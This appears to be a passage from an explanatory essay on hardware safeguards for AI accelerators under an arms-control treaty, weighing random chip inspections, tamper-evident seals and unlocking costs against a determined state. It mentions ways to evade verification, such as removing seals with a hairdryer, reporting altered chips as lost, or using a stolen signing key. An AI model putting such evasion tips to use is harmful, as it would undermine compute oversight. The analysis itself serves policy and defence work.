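The EU treats a smartcard attack as impractical if it needs more than 500 samples. That limit would also be unsafe for accelerators, since the owner of 16,000 could sacrifice 500 and still have 97% of the fleet.

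### Whether a state could defeat any such scheme

A state with physical possession of the chips could hire the best specialists, buy any equipment and work for years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that even FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for bank security modules, wasn't written with state attackers explicitly in scope.

A state might weaken the protection before the chips are made. Petrie and Aarne point out that countries subject to a treaty may help design the hardware that checks their compliance. Such a country could, for example, steer the designers towards an enclosure that is vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

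Petrie and Aarne reply that protection doesn't have to be perfect if it makes cheating not worthwhile. Ansari similarly argues that the goal should be evidence of tampering, like the evidence international inspectors seek at nuclear sites, rather than hardware nobody can defeat. How well this reply works depends on what the state wants and whether it minds being caught.

Random inspection works best against a state that wants to unlock many chips in secret. Suppose the state has tampered with 1,600 of 16,000 accelerators. If inspectors choose 50 at random and always recognise tampering, they have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is about 92%. If the state has altered only 160 chips, inspectors who always recognise tampering would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

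These figures depend on inspectors having access to every chip and on good seals. ENISA warns that an attacker can remove some tamper-evident stickers with a hairdryer. A state might also hide altered chips by reporting them as lost, so inspectors would need to treat a large number of missing chips as a violation.

People can keep a large deception secret for a while. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they falsely passed emissions tests. Their arms-control example is less convincing. They say inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made secret violations harder, but the treaty had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large weapons programme in breach of it.

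A state that breaks a treaty openly can keep inspectors out, so only the hardware can slow it down. Suppose each of 16,000 accelerators takes 180 hours of skilled work to unlock. A thousand specialists, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 17 months. That is a substantial part of the three or four years the chips are useful at the frontier, and it would give other countries time to respond. If the state reduced the work to eight hours per chip, the same team would finish in 16 working days.

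The protection is strong enough if defeating it costs a state more per device than getting the same computing power another way, such as by making its own chips or buying unprotected ones, even if the state could afford the attack. Making the protection stronger than that would achieve little, because the state would switch to the cheaper source.

The reply fails when one success is enough. If a state wants to copy a valuable model from a single accelerator, *n* is 1 and the attack is worthwhile whenever *V* exceeds *F* + *E*. Inspecting 50 of 16,000 chips would have only a 0.3% chance of finding the altered one, and the state would already have the model. The reply also fails against a software flaw or stolen signing key that lets an attacker unlock the whole fleet remotely, because *E* falls almost to zero and inspectors may find no physical trace.

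Protection strong enough for these cases isn't ready. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop protection against tampering by states. Ansari gives the same range for on-chip controls, followed by another four years for wide deployment, and credits it to Aarne and colleagues. The two papers may be repeating a single estimate. Ansari adds that such controls would be practical to introduce because a few companies currently make most advanced chips, but that this concentration may not last.
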